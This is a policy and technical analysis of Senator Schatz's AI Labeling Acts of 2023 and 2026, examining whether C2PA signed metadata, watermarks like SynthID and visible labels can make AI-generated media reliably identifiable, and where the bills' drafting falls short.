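# Can the AI content labels in Brian Schatz's bills work in practice?

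## What Schatz's two bills would require

Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, has twice introduced a bill called the AI Labeling Act, which would make AI companies label what their systems generate. The practical question for both bills is whether a law can make companies attach labels that last and that people can rely on. A label falls short if it disappears when somebody crops the picture, or if anybody can add it to a genuine photograph. The value of either bill therefore depends on how well labeling techniques work as much as on how the bill words companies' duties.

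Schatz introduced the *AI Labeling Act of 2023* (S. 2691) on July 27, 2023 with John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, and announced it that October. It did not become law (Music Business Worldwide, *US senators revive bill that would force AI-generated audio, video and images*, 2026). On June 24, 2026, he introduced the *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (S. 4915) with John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and the three senators announced it the next day.

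Schatz's reasons for wanting labels have hardly changed. In the floor speech announcing the first bill, which the Office of Senator Brian Schatz published with *Schatz Calls For AI-Generated Content To Be Clearly Labeled To Combat Misinformation*, he granted that "Deception is not new" but worried about its speed and scale, since a con artist with a generative tool needs only a few minutes. His examples were fake images of an explosion at the Pentagon, advertisements with Tom Hanks's likeness, doctored audio of elected officials, and phone calls in the cloned voice of a relative who has supposedly been kidnapped. He argued that the problem of telling human work from machine work has "a very straightforward solution", and that a label "puts the onus where it belongs", on companies. *Warner, Schatz, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Provide More Transparency* (2026), from the Office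 of Senator Mark Warner, quotes him as saying of the second bill that "if any digital content is made by AI, it should be labeled", though the bill itself is much narrower than that.

S. 4915 went to the Senate Commerce Committee, as its predecessor had. In August 2026, the bill tracker PolicySoup still listed it there in *S. 4915 (119th) Congressional Activities*, with no hearing or amendment on record. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027. The next Congress may be more receptive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report Democratic majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. If Schatz tries a third time, he will probably start from the 2026 text.

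### One video, from generator to viewer

Suppose someone asks an AI video generator for ten seconds of smoke pouring from a city hall and posts the clip on a large social network, where a stranger sees it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, divides this process into creation, publication and consumption in *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024). Most of the 2026 bill's duties apply at creation.

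The company behind the generator must add a visible label, meaning a notice that a person can see or hear, before the generator outputs the clip. The 2026 bill requires this notice to be "clear and conspicuous" and embedded in the content, so a caption burned into the frames would seem to qualify, but a line of text beside the video player would not.

The company must also attach a machine-readable disclosure, which is hidden data that marks the clip as AI-generated and gives the system and version that made it, the date and time, and "any other relevant information". The disclosure need not identify the user. The bill's phrase "bind or embed" appears to allow either of the two main ways to carry such data, metadata and watermarks. Metadata is stored in the file alongside the video, much as a camera stores the date of a photograph. The company can sign it cryptographically so that software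 can later check who wrote it and whether anything has changed. A watermark is part of the content itself. The generator slightly alters pixel values or sound in a pattern that people do not notice but a detector can read.

The facts a label must include affect which labeling method a company can use. NIST notes that some watermarks can hold arbitrary data, while others may encode only their own presence. With a presence-only watermark, a detector could identify the generator that made a clip, but not when the clip was made. A company relying on watermarks would need one that holds more data, or would have to put the details in metadata as well.

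Next comes detection. The company must make sure that users and large platforms can find out, "without undue financial burden", that the clip came from AI, and can read the hidden data. If a widely available tool already does this, pointing people to it with clear instructions is enough. Otherwise the company has to provide a tool of its own. "Detector" is a slippery word here, because it covers software that reads a recorded mark and also software that looks for statistical traces of AI in unmarked content. The second kind cannot recover a version number or a timestamp, so the bill in effect demands the first. (NIST mentions another possibility, in which the AI company keeps copies of its past outputs and compares a suspicious file against them, but adds that researchers have not studied the idea much.)

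The platform's duties begin when the user uploads the clip. They apply to public-facing sites and apps, including search engines, that are mainly for sharing content among users or searching for it, and that have either 10 million monthly users in the United States or more than $1.5 billion in yearly revenue. Such a platform must clearly identify the clip as AI-generated if it carries the machine-readable disclosure, and must not remove that disclosure, even when passing the clip to another platform. It must let people who share content show other users its provenance, the record of its origin and changes. It must also make a good-faith effort to counter the "liar's dividend", the benefit a person gains by dismissing a real recording as an AI fake.

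The platform has to display only the disclosure it finds in the file, and it doesn't have to look for AI-made clips that arrive without one. The stranger therefore learns nothing from the platform unless the hidden data survives as the clip is shared, and platforms have so far been inconsistent at preserving signed metadata. If the data is gone, the stranger has only the caption in the frames, assuming nobody has cropped it out.

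Separately, anyone who offers an AI chatbot to the public must disclose that it is one. If our user made the clip with a chatbot, they would see that notice, but it would not be attached to the video.

A cloned voice on the telephone, one of Schatz's own examples, passes through no social network or search engine, so the platform duties don't apply. The only protection left is any notice the voice generator embedded in the audio. A scammer has an incentive to pick a generator that embeds none, or to cut the notice out before calling. The bill has separate rules against tampering with labels, but those help only after the scam has happened, if at all.

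### Which content counts

These duties apply only to "covered AI-generated content," and the 2026 definition has two parts. The use of AI must materially add to, alter or remove the meaning that a reasonable person would take from an image, video or audio recording. A reasonable person must also believe that the content did not come from generative AI. The 2023 bill had a requirement similar to the first part but no equivalent of the second. Under the new wording, a cartoon dragon that everyone recognizes as AI art needs no label. A photograph with AI-corrected colors probably needs none either, because its meaning has not changed.

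This is sensible as policy but awkward to implement. The generator has to add its marks when it creates the content, before anyone has seen the output, so software would have to predict, clip by clip, whether a reasonable person would be fooled. Labeling everything would be technically simple, but it would remove the limit that the second part was meant to set. The drafters seem to have anticipated some of this, since they ask for research on how to inform consumers without overwhelming them.

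They also call for official examples to guide enforcement, but the wording is flawed. The examples must show content that AI created or substantially modified, whose meaning AI changed, that looks realistic, and that does not count as covered. Read literally, this requires examples that meet nearly every condition of the definition yet fall outside it. Presumably the drafters wanted examples of both covered and uncovered content.

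### From permanent labels to a working group

The largest technical difference between the bills is how long a label has to last. The 2023 bill required both the visible notice and the metadata to be "permanent or unable to be easily removed by subsequent users", as far as the technology allowed. This made the AI company responsible for durability, but the qualifier left the extent of that duty open to dispute. A company could argue that no label is permanent and that it therefore had to do little, while a regulator could answer that it had to use the most durable technique on the market.

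The 2026 bill has no such requirement for companies. It assigns the problem to a working group that NIST would convene with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that would enforce the labeling duties. The group would include AI developers, platforms, news organizations, privacy experts and academics, among others. One of its tasks would be to consider how to make labels and provenance data "indelible, tamper-resistant, and tamper-evident", as far as that is economically and technically feasible. A tamper-evident record shows that somebody has altered it, but this doesn't help if the record has been deleted. Making a mark indelible would prevent its removal, though the mark could still be inaccurate.

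The same group must advise the FTC on "the technical and economic feasibility of the requirements of this Act". Congress would therefore impose the duties before learning whether companies can carry them out. That order is defensible, because deadlines tend to spur action and the industry has had years to agree on labels voluntarily. Still, the sponsors have not settled whether the requirements are feasible. The group would also have to decide how accurate a detection tool must be, because the bill sets no figure.

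The 2026 bill also drops the labeling requirement for text. The 2023 bill required a disclosure on AI-written text, including a chatbot's answers, with the same demand for permanence. That was its hardest requirement to meet, since anyone can copy a paragraph without the file's metadata. The 2026 bill defines "digital content" as images, video and audio, and asks the working group only for recommendations on text. Some supporters may have missed this change. The Authors Guild endorsed the new bill because readers deserve to know "whether what they're reading was written by a human author", according to the announcement from Warner's office, but the bill would not require a label on the text of AI-written books.

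The bill defines a chatbot as a kind of "generative artificial intelligence system", which it defines as a system that creates or modifies digital content. Because the bill's definition of digital content leaves out text, a chatbot that produces only text would, on a literal reading, be exempt from the chatbot notice. The drafters clearly did not intend this, because the chatbot definition mentions systems that post text. Most of the big assistants also produce images or speech, so the rule would cover them anyway, but the operator of a simple text-only customer-service bot might argue that it doesn't apply.

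### Duties that point to unwritten standards

The most troublesome gap in the senators' draft of S. 4915, which Curtis's office posted, is timing. The draft would require the machine-readable disclosure to conform to, or work with, "the standards specified by the Commission and the Working Group", but neither body has written any. NIST would have 90 days after enactment to set up the group, and the group would then have a year to publish, so the standards could arrive about fifteen months after the law.

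The draft appears to set no start date for the labeling duties, and a federal statute without one ordinarily takes effect on the day it is enacted. Companies would then owe disclosures that conform to standards nobody has drafted. A court might well treat the conformity requirement as inactive until the standards exist. The FTC could also reduce the problem, since the bill lets it make exceptions by regulation, "such as for de minimis pieces of content". But it would have to go through public notice and comment first, and the bill sets no deadline for that. A clause delaying the duties until some months after the standards are published would easily fix the problem.

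The bill also offers a safe harbor. It allows but does not require the FTC to specify interoperable standards, and any company or platform that follows them "shall be deemed in compliance". For AI companies this would be the most valuable provision in the bill, since a company that followed the standards would not be in breach merely because its watermark failed to survive a screenshot. Only standards that the FTC establishes bring this protection, so even if the working group published an excellent specification on schedule, companies would have no safe harbor until the FTC acted. If it did act, the law's practical strength would depend far more on the standards it approved than on the statute itself.

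The draft places the labeling duties on each "provider" of a generative AI system but does not define the word. The provider of a video model might be the company that trains it, the app that rents access to it, or both. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run at home, it is unclear whether the provider is the original developer or the person running it. The 2023 bill was clearer about which companies had which duties. It placed separate duties on developers and on companies that license their systems. Each had to forbid the removal of labels in its contracts, obtain a certification that users would comply, and cut off those who did not. That scheme would not work well for a downloaded model, because there is no access to cut off.

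The 2026 draft also doesn't define "clear and conspicuous", the phrase it uses for both the visible label and the chatbot notice. The 2023 bill defined it in detail. A visual notice had to stand out by its size, contrast, location and time on screen, and it had to be unavoidable. For content with both picture and sound, the notice had to be both seen and heard, so the city hall clip would have needed a spoken warning as well as a caption. The FTC has long experience applying the phrase to advertising, so companies would have some guidance, but the agency and the courts would have to decide whether a small icon in the corner for two seconds is enough.

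### What NIST made of the techniques

NIST, the agency that would convene the working group, has already assessed the tools. After consulting outside experts and the public, it concluded in a November 2024 overview that "None of these techniques offer comprehensive solutions on their own". How useful each one is depends on the setting and on how well people implement it. NIST added that nobody had yet fully examined how well many of the approaches work, and that most might be years away from widespread use on mobile devices. It also warned that labels can backfire. A genuine photograph with accurate provenance information can still mislead when someone posts it out of context, and the label then leads people to trust it more than they should.

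Part of NIST's assessment supports a mandate. NIST expects many of these techniques to work better if companies adopt them widely and in a coordinated way, which is hard to achieve through voluntary schemes but could be achieved by federal law. It also suggests combining techniques, such as a robust hidden watermark, which is likely to survive transfer between platforms, and signed metadata, which holds a fuller record but may be lost along the way. The 2026 bill does combine a visible label with hidden data. But for the hidden data, the phrase "bind or embed" allows either metadata or a watermark, so a company could comply with metadata alone unless the eventual standards require both.

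## Signed metadata and what platforms do with it

A company that met the duty with metadata alone would almost certainly use the open standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. C2PA's metadata, known publicly as Content Credentials, relies on old and dependable cryptography, and most problems arise after the file leaves the generator.

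### How a signed label works

When the generator finishes the clip of smoke over city hall, the AI company's software writes a manifest, a signed record of where the file came from and how people have edited it. In a reply to critics of the standard, C2PA (2025) divides a manifest into three parts. The assertions are separate statements, such as that an AI system made the clip, which system, and when. The claim ties those statements together, and the signature seals the claim.

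C2PA's technical specification (2026) requires a standard manifest to contain exactly one "hard binding", the assertion that ties the manifest to this clip alone. To make one, the software runs the clip through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different number. The software puts this number in the manifest, then signs the claim with a private key, which only the company holds. Anyone with the matching public key can use it to check the signature but not to produce one. A certificate connects the public key to the company's name, and a certificate authority, an organization that checks identities, vouches for the certificate. Web browsers use the same system to confirm that a bank's site belongs to the bank.

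A validator, the software that checks a manifest, finds the manifest, verifies its signature, and checks whether the certificate traces back to an authority on C2PA's trust list. Then it hashes the clip again and compares the result with the hash stored in the manifest.

If somebody has altered the clip, the two numbers differ and the check fails in the same way whether a forger painted out a fire engine or a website compressed the video. If somebody has stripped the manifest, there is nothing to check. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) gives the result as "No Content Credentials found", which is also the result for a file that never had any.

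An untrusted signer is harder for a layperson to spot. Anyone can issue themselves a certificate, as NIST points out, and the signature will still be mathematically correct. C2PA calls such a file "valid" and reserves "trusted" for files whose signer is on its list. Many people would presumably take "valid" to mean that nothing is wrong with the file.

NIST compares a trusted signature to notarization. It shows that the signer attested to the metadata and that nobody has changed it since, but the signer may have been wrong. For example, a camera might sign a picture as a photograph after its built-in AI had altered the scene. This is less of a problem for AI labels, because a company that runs a video generator knows whether the generator made a clip and has little reason to claim other people's videos as its own.

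### The standard in late 2026

By July 2026 the standard had reached version 2.4, which covers the common image, video and audio formats as well as live video. C2PA opened a conformance program in June 2025 to test whether products follow the specification and protect their keys. By mid-May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, according to C2PA. More than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue. Fifty-four products is a small base for a federal mandate, especially since the program also covers products that only read Content Credentials. A company outside the program can still say it follows the standard, but other companies' software may not recognize its labels.

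The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is working on its own edition, ISO 22144, which still appears to be a draft. The German standards body DIN lists it as a draft on its project page, *Authenticity of information* (2025). ASIS&T, an association of information scientists, reports in its notice *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information* that the draft is on ISO's fast track, where a positive vote leads to publication.

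This year's advances in factoring do not threaten the signatures. C2PA permits RSA signatures, which are secure only as long as nobody can factor a very large number. PostQuantum.com reported in September 2026, in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, that the factoring record had reached 896 bits. C2PA requires RSA keys of at least 2,048 bits. Factoring a 2,048-bit key would take more than ten billion times as much work, by the usual estimate for the number field sieve, the standard factoring method. C2PA also permits elliptic-curve signatures, which do not depend on factoring.

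### Getting a stripped manifest back

C2PA calls its method for recovering stripped metadata Durable Content Credentials. The AI company keeps a copy of the manifest in an online repository and hides an identifier in the clip as a watermark. If the manifest is stripped, a checking tool reads the identifier and fetches the copy. The identifier can be short because the details the bill requires are in the stored copy.

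A tool can also search the repository by fingerprint, a number computed from how the clip looks or sounds, which stays much the same after small changes. Fingerprints can match the wrong file, so C2PA recommends that a person review the matches. Either method needs a repository that outsiders can search. NIST found in 2024 that such repositories were not yet widespread. C2PA has since described a common way to query them, but it was still discussing how a tool should find the right one.

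*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), written for Microsoft, a founder of C2PA, examines how much recovery helps. It assumes favorable conditions, in which the company generates and signs the content on its own secure servers, adds a watermark, stores a fingerprint, and links all three. It lists 60 combinations of results that a checker might find after various attacks and errors. Twenty of these give high confidence. The combinations in its table fall into four groups.

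| What the checker finds | Combinations | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest attached, hash matches | 16 | High |
| Watermark leads to a stored manifest, hash matches | 4 | High |
| Watermark found, but the hash differs or the stored manifest is missing | 20 | Low or none |
| No readable watermark, and no attached manifest that matches | 20 | Very low or none |

Some of these kinds of outcome are far more common than others, so 20 out of 60 does not mean that a third of checks succeed. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no usable record until more companies adopt C2PA.

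Both routes to high confidence need an exact hash match. The watermark route therefore helps when a platform has deleted the manifest but left the clip's data unchanged. But platforms commonly resize and compress uploads, and then the hash no longer matches even if the watermark is intact.

This bar is higher than the bill requires. Young and colleagues wanted to know whether a file is an exact copy of what the company signed, but the bill's label needs only evidence that the clip came from an AI system. If a platform shrinks the city hall clip and the watermark still leads to a manifest in which an AI company recorded making it, an AI label would still be accurate. Ten of the 20 combinations in the table's third row are of this kind. In the other ten, the checker finds the watermark but cannot retrieve the manifest, though the watermark alone may be enough to identify the generator. So about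 40 of the 60 combinations could support an AI label, if the watermark is hard to forge.

That proviso matters because somebody who copies a watermark onto a genuine photograph can make the checker fetch the wrong manifest. A hash check would expose the mismatch, but without one the label rests on the watermark alone. Young and colleagues suggest that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results, or at least mark weaker ones clearly. Their first option seems too strict for a label that reads "probably AI-generated", but about right for one that names a particular company as the maker of a scandalous image.

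### What platforms did with labeled files

All this depends on platforms looking for the metadata. In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested whether they do. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labeled 169, or about 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labeled only videos made with its in-app tool.

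For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator uploaded more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools to the same five platforms. Every platform except Instagram had improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images. Labeling depended on the tool, the platform and the device Indicator used for the upload.

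These tests were easy because the posts came from large companies' tools and nobody was trying to hide anything, so the rates for deceptive content are probably lower.

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which maintains metadata standards for the news industry, explained many of the misses. Meta's generator used an older, unsigned IPTC tag instead of Content Credentials, even though Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. According to IPTC, LinkedIn read C2PA manifests but not that tag, so it caught everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. Pinterest read both formats but could not interpret Google's more complex version of C2PA. LinkedIn and Pinterest therefore each missed one of the three generators, which fits their shared score of 67%. Instagram seemed to read the IPTC tag and ignore C2PA.

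A platform can read a file's manifest, label the post and then delete the manifest, so a labeled post may contain a file with no metadata. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made one video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms with default settings. All eight stripped the credentials. Only YouTube gave users any notice, placing the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to see. A single video cannot give a failure rate, but it is unlikely that all eight platforms stripped the credentials by chance.

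A mandate could fix much of this. Meta would have to attach a fuller disclosure, since a tag that shows only AI origin does not give the system version or the time. OpenAI would have to mark output from the version of Sora it offered to software developers, which the Post found added neither a visible mark nor Content Credentials. A common standard would end the mismatch between formats, and YouTube could no longer put its notice in a hidden description if the FTC decided that doing so does not "clearly identify" a video.

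The ban on removing disclosures would also help, but it needs careful wording. A platform that compresses the city hall clip and copies the old manifest into the new file has removed nothing, but the hash will not match and the clip will look tampered with. To avoid this, the platform would have to sign a new manifest that records the compression and refers back to the original. Young and colleagues recommend that platforms explore this, and the standards under the bill could require it.

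The bill does not address other failures. Platforms need only display disclosures that arrive in the file, so an uploader can avoid the label by posting a screenshot. C2PA warns users against taking screenshots and exporting files through tools that drop metadata. Indicator found that the device affected the outcome, which suggests that some labels also disappear by accident, perhaps in a phone's photo software. The bill places no duty on the makers of that software. Platforms also cannot display a disclosure that a generator never added.

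Platforms are trying other ways to catch such files. Instagram is giving creators more responsibility for labeling their AI images and videos (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*), and Facebook is changing its rules to limit the reach of unlabeled AI content (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook expands AI disclosures*). Both policies work best on people willing to be honest. X is testing software that detects and tags AI posts automatically (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*), which could catch unmarked files but would also make some wrong guesses. Young and colleagues speculate that Microsoft's own detectors might be about 95% accurate on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them, and they cite research that found off-the-shelf image detectors had less than 70% precision.

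### Real photographs with AI labels

An accurate label can also mislead. Suppose a photographer catches a mayor accepting an envelope of cash. The mayor's aide uploads the photograph to an AI editor, erases some litter from the pavement, and posts the result. The editor signs a manifest that truthfully records that AI modified part of the image. If a platform reduces this to "AI-generated," the mayor can use the label to dismiss the photograph as fake. Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack, and it requires no hacking.

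It can also happen without an attacker. Vít's Czech article *Když fotíte realitu a sociální síť vidí AI* describes people who simply took a photograph and then saw "Made with AI" or "AI info" appear on it. Phone apps may touch up pictures with AI without the owner noticing.

The bill's "materially alters" test applies only to when the AI company must label content. Removing litter from a photograph seems not to meet that test, because it doesn't change what the photograph means, but a cautious company would label everything anyway. The platform must then identify anything that carries the disclosure as AI-generated.

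The result would also undercut the bill's clause on the liar's dividend, since the mayor could cite the platform's label as evidence. Young and colleagues propose that checking sites show where in the picture the edit occurred, with a thumbnail of the original where possible. C2PA manifests can hold this information, and they already distinguish creating a file from editing one. A platform could show "edited with AI" in the feed and give the details when a user clicks. It would be worth writing this "edited with AI" category into the standards, because a plain "AI-generated" badge on every disclosure would harm honest photographers.

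A signature on the original is the photographer's best defense against claims that a real image is fake. Young and colleagues call it "the only trustable protection." Some recent cameras and phones from Google, Nikon, Leica and Canon can already sign pictures. The bill would require platforms to let users show these signed records, but it would not make camera makers add them. According to Young and colleagues, California's AI Transparency Act will require makers of new recording devices to offer signing from 2028. Even then, many people who film something important will have older phones, and viewers used to signatures may doubt their footage.

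### Private information and stolen keys

Many platforms reasonably strip metadata because it can reveal when, where and with what device someone took a picture. NIST warns that in extreme cases such leaks could enable human rights abuses. It adds that if a manifest links to more data on a website, the site's operator could track the people who check the file.

C2PA replies that its standard lets users redact sensitive details and calls for creators to opt in. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* objects that a company's implementation could override those protections, and NIST notes that nobody can enforce the recommendations. A federal mandate would remove the choice to opt in for covered AI content. Most of the data the bill lists are fairly harmless, but "any other relevant information" is vague. For example, a manifest can hold the user's prompt, which can be very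 personal. The standards should exclude prompts unless the user agrees. They should also let platforms delete a location while keeping the AI disclosure, so that the ban on removal does not force them to publish somebody's address.

A thief with a company's private key can sign false statements in the company's name, and an attacker who breaks into a certificate authority can obtain certificates for invented identities. C2PA fairly points out that websites and PDF signatures have relied on the same kind of certificates for decades, but NIST notes that revoked and expired certificates are harder to handle for media. A browser checks a bank's certificate on each visit, whereas someone may want to verify a news photograph ten years after the signer's certificate has expired. C2PA allows a trusted outside service to timestamp the signature, which shows that the certificate was valid at the time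 of signing.

How well a signing key can be protected depends on where it is kept. An AI company that signs in its own data center can guard the key closely, and most of the popular generators run that way. A camera that works offline has to store the key on the device, and NIST reports that some experts doubt whether special security chips can protect it there. Home computers are less secure still, because the owner can modify any program on the machine, including the one that writes the manifest. Young and colleagues expect signing on such devices to produce AI content without manifests and real content marked as synthetic. C2PA now records a security level in each signer's certificate so that platforms can treat weaker signatures with more caution, but when the study appeared in January there was no guidance on how to show those levels to the public.

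## Watermarks, visible labels and their removal

A watermark can survive when a platform compresses a video and drops its metadata, because the signal is in the picture or sound itself. Current watermarks hold up well to compression and cropping, but deliberate removal is much harder to withstand. Researchers keep finding ways to remove them, and the penalties in Schatz's bills would deter only some people from trying.

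### Hiding a signal and reading it back

To watermark an image, software needs a feature it can change without people noticing, a rule for changing it, and a detector that recognizes the result. NIST describes several options. The simplest overwrites the least important bit of chosen pixels, which shifts their color imperceptibly, but compression or cropping can erase the mark. A sturdier method separates a picture into frequencies, from broad shading to fine texture, or a sound into low and high tones, and slightly alters the balance between them. Many image generators start from random noise and refine it into a picture, so a company can also plant a pattern in that noise.

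*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the version of Google's SynthID for images and video frames, which uses two neural networks. An encoder takes a finished image and produces a nearly identical copy that contains the mark, and a decoder checks whether an image contains it. During training, software crops, compresses or otherwise alters the marked images before they reach the decoder, so the networks learn a pattern that tends to survive these changes. A limit on how much the copy can differ from the original keeps the pattern invisible. Because the encoder works on finished images, Google can use one system for all its image models. By October 2025, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

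Watermark designers have to balance capacity (how much data the mark holds), robustness and distortion. Repeating the data helps a detector correct errors but uses up capacity. A stronger signal leaves room for more data but is easier to see. Watermarks are also harder to hide in some pictures than in others, and Gowal and colleagues had particular trouble with black-and-white photographs, logos and sparse drawings.

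Suppose the generator hides a fixed 64-bit pattern in the city hall clip, and the detector reports a match when at least 56 bits agree. In an unmarked clip, each bit agrees by chance half the time, so a false alarm is as likely as getting at least 56 heads in 64 coin tosses, or about 2.8 in 10 billion. The detector still almost always finds the mark if editing flips 5% of the bits in a marked clip, but usually misses it if editing flips 20%. Lowering the threshold to 50 bits would catch many of the clips it misses at 20%, but would also make false alarms more likely.

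| Bits that must match | False alarms on unmarked clips | Detection with 5% of bits flipped | Detection with 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 of 64 | 2.8 in 10 billion | More than 99% | About 8% |
| 50 of 64 | 3.5 in 1 million | More than 99.9% | About 71% |

A platform that checked a billion unmarked clips would probably flag none wrongly at the higher threshold, but about 3,500 at the lower one. These estimates assume that each bit fails independently, which may not be true of real edits. Gowal and colleagues warn that false positive rates calculated from such assumptions have proved misleading, so they measure theirs on large sets of real images.

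Recognizing a known pattern is also easier than reading a message. Sixty-four bits can hold a time in seconds and short codes for the system and its version, which are the main facts that the 2026 bill requires. But the detector would not know this message in advance, so every bit would have to arrive intact. With 5% of bits flipped, all 64 survive less than 4% of the time. Storing each bit five times and taking a majority vote raises the figure to about 93%, but the mark then needs 320 bits. Other codes are more efficient than repetition, but they all use extra bits too. This is a good argument for C2PA's approach of hiding only a short identifier.

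### How well SynthID holds up

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to outside partners. They set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked images. At that threshold, it found more than 99% of marked images after a wide range of common edits, and more than 98% in the hardest setting that combined several edits.

Those are impressive results, but a 0.1% false positive rate would still produce a million false alarms per billion unmarked uploads. A large platform would need a stricter threshold, which would lower detection somewhat. If the working group under the 2026 bill sets accuracy criteria, it should specify both the false positive rate and the detection rate, since a company can improve either one by worsening the other.

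EBU Spotlight, a European Broadcasting Union site, cautions that SynthID could struggle with very compressed or heavily edited files. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of a state bill, describes watermarking as "in its infancy" and says that screenshots and compression strip marks relatively easily. That is too pessimistic about the best image watermarks, though it may be fair to weaker ones. NIST found in 2024 that researchers had studied audio and video marks less thoroughly than image marks, so Google's image results may not apply to cloned voices.

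### Labels that people can see

A visible label needs no detector and still works when someone forwards a clip through a private chat. But a small caption is easy to crop out, and NIST notes that people sometimes do so by accident. A larger one is harder to crop out but obscures more of the picture. India's government proposed in 2025 that identifying marks cover 10% of an image, which few artists or advertisers would welcome.

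Young and colleagues say that novices can remove visible labels and paste them onto genuine photographs. The researchers still see value in such labels for establishing a habit of disclosure among people who mean no harm. They suggest that regulators who require visible labels support one standard design, and that platforms explore checking each label against the signed data in the file. The 2026 bill requires neither, though the working group could recommend both.

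California no longer requires AI companies to offer visible labels. Its AI Transparency Act, which took effect on August 2, 2026, originally made them give users the option of adding one. SB 1000, an amendment enacted on September 30 with immediate effect, deleted that requirement but kept the one for hidden disclosures, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains. The amendment's author argued that visible labels lead people to assume anything unlabeled is authentic. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, an advocacy group, objected that visible labels remain the most accessible way for consumers to learn where content came from.

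Both points are right, but they concern different viewers. Someone who receives the city hall clip from a friend is unlikely to run it through a detector, so the caption may be their only warning. Someone who sees a copy with the caption removed may trust it more because other AI clips have captions. Schatz's bill leaves that risk in place, and its visible label requirement would probably do more to inform people about honestly shared clips than to expose dishonest ones.

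### Can any watermark resist a determined attacker?

The best-known argument that none can comes from Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without significantly lowering the quality of the content. A weak watermark resists only a specified set of changes. They prove that strong watermarking is impossible under two assumptions:

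- The attacker can judge whether an altered output answers the original prompt as well as the marked output did.
- The attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often and that, over many repetitions, can lead to almost any other good output.

To avoid false alarms, a detector must treat only a small fraction of all possible good outputs as marked. In the proof, an attacker keeps making small changes to a marked output and rejects any that reduce quality. After enough changes, the result is close to a random choice from all the good outputs, most of which carry no mark. A secret key doesn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to know how the watermark works.

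The attacker's job is also easier because they don't have to preserve the original clip. Someone who wants to start a panic about city hall can use any convincing clip of smoke.

How well the proof applies in practice depends on whether its two assumptions are realistic. Zhang and colleagues expected both to become easier to satisfy as AI improved, and AI models have become far better judges of quality since 2023. The assumption about small changes is harder to assess. Turning one good video into a substantially different one may take a great many of them, and each must leave the motion and lighting believable. The team tested its attack mainly on text, but also removed two image watermarks with only minor loss of quality. In discussing text watermarks, NIST points out that such proofs rely on varying assumptions about the attacker and may not hold in every practical setting, and the same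 caution seems reasonable for video.

NIST describes a separate proof that image watermarks can be removed if the marked image's pixels stay close to those of an unmarked original. SynthID appears to be this kind of watermark. The proof doesn't cover marks that shape the whole generation process, although researchers have removed some of those too.

The experimental results alone are discouraging. Young and colleagues cite recent research in which researchers removed image and audio watermarks almost perfectly with minimal loss of quality. NIST reports that researchers have also forged a wide variety of image watermarks, reducing detectors' performance by around 5 to 20%.

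Young and colleagues conclude that some legislatures have demanded "measures that are not technically feasible". Their main example is California's requirement that disclosures be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Microsoft has an interest in saying this because it has to comply with such laws, but Google's engineers agree that perfect security is impossible. California's law requires permanence only as far as technically feasible, so it is less unreasonable than the quotation suggests. The same qualifier made the duty in the 2023 bill very open to dispute.

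Watermarks can still be useful even though they can be removed. Most people who share AI clips have no reason to remove a mark, and many won't know one is there. Zhang and colleagues think weak watermarks can still make misinformation more expensive or inconvenient to produce. Young and colleagues expect recoverable provenance to help against hobbyists, but not against government-backed attackers. A sensible standard would list the ordinary edits a mark must survive, without requiring the mark to be permanent.

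### Penalties for removal and forgery

Besides contracts and certifications, the U.S. Senate draft of the 2023 bill relied on companies cutting off users they had "reason to believe" had removed a label. But users would normally remove labels on their own computers after downloading a clip, so the company would seldom find out. A user who did lose access could switch to another generator.

The U.S. Senate draft of the 2026 bill instead bars anyone from certain kinds of deception. A person may not add provenance information that they know is false if they intend to deceive or are substantially likely to. They also may not knowingly distribute, for financial benefit, covered AI content without its disclosure or genuine content with an AI disclosure. The bill also bans making or offering tools designed and promoted to remove or forge disclosures.

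These bans do not seem to cover someone who strips the marks from the city hall clip with an ordinary video editor and posts it without comment, only to frighten people. That person has added no false information, made no money and offered nobody a tool. If they wrote "I filmed this", the ban on false provenance information might apply. The drafters probably meant to cover removal itself, because the bill exempts good-faith researchers who remove disclosures.

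The ban on tools is sensibly narrow, since ordinary editing software can crop out a caption and Congress presumably doesn't want to outlaw that. But the ban might not cover a tool that somebody releases without advertising its purpose. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 uses similar language to ban tools for breaking copy protection, and such tools are still easy to find.

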